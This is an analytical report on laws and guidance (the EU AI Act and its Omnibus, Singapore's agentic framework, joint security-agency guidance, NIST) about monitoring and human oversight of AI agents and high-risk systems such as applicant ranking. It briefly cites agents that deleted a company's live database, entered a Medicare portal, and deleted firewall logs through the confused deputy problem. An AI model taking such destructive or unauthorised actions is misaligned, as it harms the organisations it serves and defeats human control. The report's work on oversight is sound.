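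The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first set of amendments to the Act, gives the provider's intention even more weight. An AI system now serves a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. This excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or convenience.

### The duties that amount to monitoring

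Four articles together require something close to runtime monitoring of high-risk systems. They divide the work between the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system).

| Article | Who must act | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use, override its output and stop it |
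| 26 | Deployer | Give trained people the authority to oversee it, monitor how it operates, and keep its logs for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how it performs after sale |

Article 12 covers only logging. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system. A deployer that has reason to think using it endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 lets the provider combine reports from different customers, so the provider may notice a fault too rare for any one customer to detect.

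Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They don't generally have to approve each output. Oversight must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Autonomy therefore affects how closely people must oversee a high-risk system, but it can't make a system high-risk.

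Baum and colleagues point out that the usual models of human oversight depend on identifiable moments when a person can step in. A recruiter can step in when a program delivers a ranked list of applicants, but there may be no such moment with an agent that screens, messages and schedules hundreds of candidates. They write that setting rules beforehand and inspecting the results afterwards could arguably satisfy Article 14. Nobody has had to enforce the article yet, so their reading is untested.

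These duties bind companies, unlike the guidance on agents. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reason given in the amending text is that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

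An employer in the EU that ranks applicants with AI therefore has no duty under Article 26 to monitor the system until December 2027. Laws on discrimination and data protection already apply, and the postponement does not make an unfair rejection any less harmful to the applicant.

A new rule takes effect sooner, on December 2, 2026. It bars providers from selling systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if this outcome is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union lists runtime checks on prompts, content filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Even an image generator with no tools may need all of them. California's companion-chatbot law similarly requires operators to check conversations.

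### An applicant-ranking program and a coding agent

Suppose a company uses two AI systems. The first ranks 300 applicants for a job and writes a sentence about each. It has no tools, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. The second is a coding agent with a shell, which works for hours at a time under an account that can reach the company's live database.

The ranking program is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. It also profiles people, so its provider can't use the exemption for minor tasks. If the company built the program itself, it has the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. The company may also take on the provider's duties if it starts ranking applicants with a general chatbot whose developer never intended that use.

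The coding agent's purpose is to write software, which isn't in Annex III, and the agent isn't a safety component. Its ability to delete the database doesn't affect the classification, and neither would more tools or a longer unattended run. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database and the one that entered the Medicare portal would probably have fallen outside the high-risk category for the same reasons.

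The coding agent could become high-risk without any change in its permissions if managers started using it to score developers' performance, a purpose covered by the employment section of Annex III. Connecting it to a payment service would increase the damage it could do but not change its classification.

The EU AI Act does consider a model's abilities in one place. When the European Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", it can take into account the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. The resulting duties fall on the model's developer, who may not know that a coding agent built on the model has a database password.

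A test based on use has some advantages. A company knows what it bought a system for, while the system's effective permissions may take days to work out and can change overnight. The list in Annex III also draws attention to people who can't protect themselves, such as job applicants, who don't choose the employer's software and may never learn why it ranked them low. But an agent's stated purpose is no better a guide to what it can do than a tool's label. The Act doesn't imply that a system is safe to leave unmonitored if it isn't high-risk, and an operator would be wrong to assume so, because other laws, including those on data protection, still apply.

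### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The current version is a May revision by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), made after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

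The framework separates how bad a failure would be from how likely it is. Severity depends on whether the agent can write or only read, how many different actions it can take, whether they are reversible, and whether it handles sensitive data. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, and how much control an outside supplier has. Access to external systems increases both, because it lets the agent harm others and exposes the agent to hidden instructions.

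Risk also depends on the domain, so executing financial transactions is riskier than summarising internal meetings, partly because errors are less tolerable. Singapore's framework therefore combines the two tests, although it applies only to agents.

The framework's account of autonomy is less useful for deciding what to monitor. In its list of risk factors, autonomy depends on whether an agent plans its own work or follows a set procedure. An agent that follows a fixed procedure unattended for eight hours therefore has low autonomy, even though it could repeat the same mistake throughout. Elsewhere, the framework counts human involvement as part of autonomy, so an operator should read the two passages together.

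IMDA recommends logging and continuous monitoring for deployed agents, with priority for high-risk activities such as updating databases or moving money. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, but serious ones may require halting the agent until a person has reviewed them. Organisations should also require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and deny an action by default if the approval system fails. They can check whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking rejection rates and response times.

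A case study in the framework shows how hard the sorting can be. The automation company Dayos scores each type of IT request by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets and requests for access, are in the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and "permission modifications".

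Dayos calls every action in the lowest tier reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. Granting one changes what someone can see, so it is hard to distinguish from a permission modification, and the person still knows what they read after the access is revoked. Unless Dayos limits these requests to harmless systems, some belong in a higher tier.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but must ask before it edits files, runs shell commands or makes network requests. Approval to edit lasts for one session, but approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project or command, so the more powerful permission can last longer. Tencent partly compensates for this with a monitor that can require fresh approval when a previously approved kind of command looks suspicious.

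### The joint guidance from six security agencies

On April 30, 2026, the US National Security Agency and its partners released guidance on AI agents, titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; NSA, 2026). Its co-authors include the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance makes recommendations but sets no legal requirements, and its disclaimer describes the material as general.

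The agencies group the risks under five headings: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (how agents and tools depend on each other), and accountability. In one of their examples, an agent that installs security updates can write to every part of the file system. Someone without IT privileges asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

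The guidance is more cautious than Singapore's. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. Agents limited in this way may still need close monitoring, because the agencies also want controls that stop an agent from moving from a low-risk task to a riskier one. PocketOS's agent made that kind of move when it went from a job in a test environment to deleting the live database.

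The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that deployed agents have runtime monitoring that can trigger alerts or pauses. It should cover tool calls, decisions and privilege changes as well as inputs and outputs. They advise using several independent monitors and keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs. Operators should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the agent must not decide for itself when it needs approval. Several agents can jointly approve a moderate-stakes action, but a high-stakes action also needs a person's approval. Joint approval may add little protection if all the agents use the same model and share its blind spots.

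This guidance recommends monitoring the operations of all agents, so it gives an operator with a limited budget less help in deciding which to monitor first. The agencies also suggest human approval for "network egress" (data leaving the network), which needs interpretation. If this applied to every outgoing request, an agent would have to ask before each web search, and its user would soon stop reading the prompts. Approval makes more sense for destinations the operator hasn't already allowed.

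### NIST's documents and the Singapore Consensus

The joint guidance refers readers to two publications from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) applies to all AI systems. It recommends that organisations monitor how their systems behave in use, but leaves them to decide how much risk to accept. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) concerns computer networks. Its main idea is that users and devices shouldn't be trusted just because they are inside a company's network, so software has to check requests for access against a policy.

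For agents, that idea supports checking individual tool calls. Surapani and colleagues argue that software should approve or deny each call as the agent makes it, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. The joint guidance also warns against checking permissions only once, at startup.

In August 2025, NIST also proposed sets of security controls for AI systems, including separate sets for single agents and groups of agents. None of these documents creates a general legal duty for private businesses to monitor their agents.

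The Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) has no legal force either, and calls itself a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. A companion report on agents, which draws on practices at leading developers, sets out ten principles. Four of them concern agents in operation: human oversight, runtime assurance, the ability to interrupt an agent, and legibility (making its behaviour understandable).

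Bengio and colleagues add that the evidence behind the principles varies, and that practices for systems of several interacting agents are still being researched. They also think no single company can make agents reliable and secure, because developers, deployers and cloud providers each control only part of the system.

### Whether influence over people should be a fourth criterion

The applicant-ranking program would be rated harmless on write access, external actions and autonomy, because it changes no files, contacts nobody and waits for a recruiter after every list. An operator might still notice the danger by asking whether the program's text could seriously harm someone. But the operator could easily get the answer wrong, because the text looks harmless to the recruiter who reads it and the applicants it harms never see it.

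The recruiter is also a weaker safeguard than she appears. If she reads only the top 20 of 300 applications, she might remove a poor candidate near the top, but she won't see a strong one ranked 150th. The program in effect rejects the other 280 applicants without a human check, so even its low autonomy rating is misleading.

Influence over decisions about people should therefore be a fourth criterion. It should apply when a system's output helps determine whether a particular person gets a job, a university place, a loan, a benefit or medical treatment. This limit mostly answers the strongest objection, which is that almost any text can influence a decision about someone, so the criterion could cover every chatbot in an office. Stanford's scheme already does something similar by putting admissions screening in its highest tier.

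The fourth criterion also calls for a different kind of monitoring. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants have taken a career break, and the program shortlists 20 of them (4%) and 80 of the other 500 (16%). A monitor that checks rankings one at a time could miss this pattern, because each ranking may come with a plausible explanation. The employer needs to track the totals and investigate a gap like this, although a gap alone doesn't prove that the program is unfair. A recruiter can also assess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing where the program ranked them.

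X0PA, a recruitment software company whose work IMDA describes, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. It trains them to recognise cases its agents may misjudge, such as unusual career paths. This training could help with the candidates recruiters review, but they would still need to sample the rest.

Monitoring for unfair treatment can require sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities, whose use EU data-protection law restricts. The AI Act originally gave providers of high-risk systems an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The Omnibus extends this exception to deployers, so an employer can use such data to check the program it uses to rank applicants, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.
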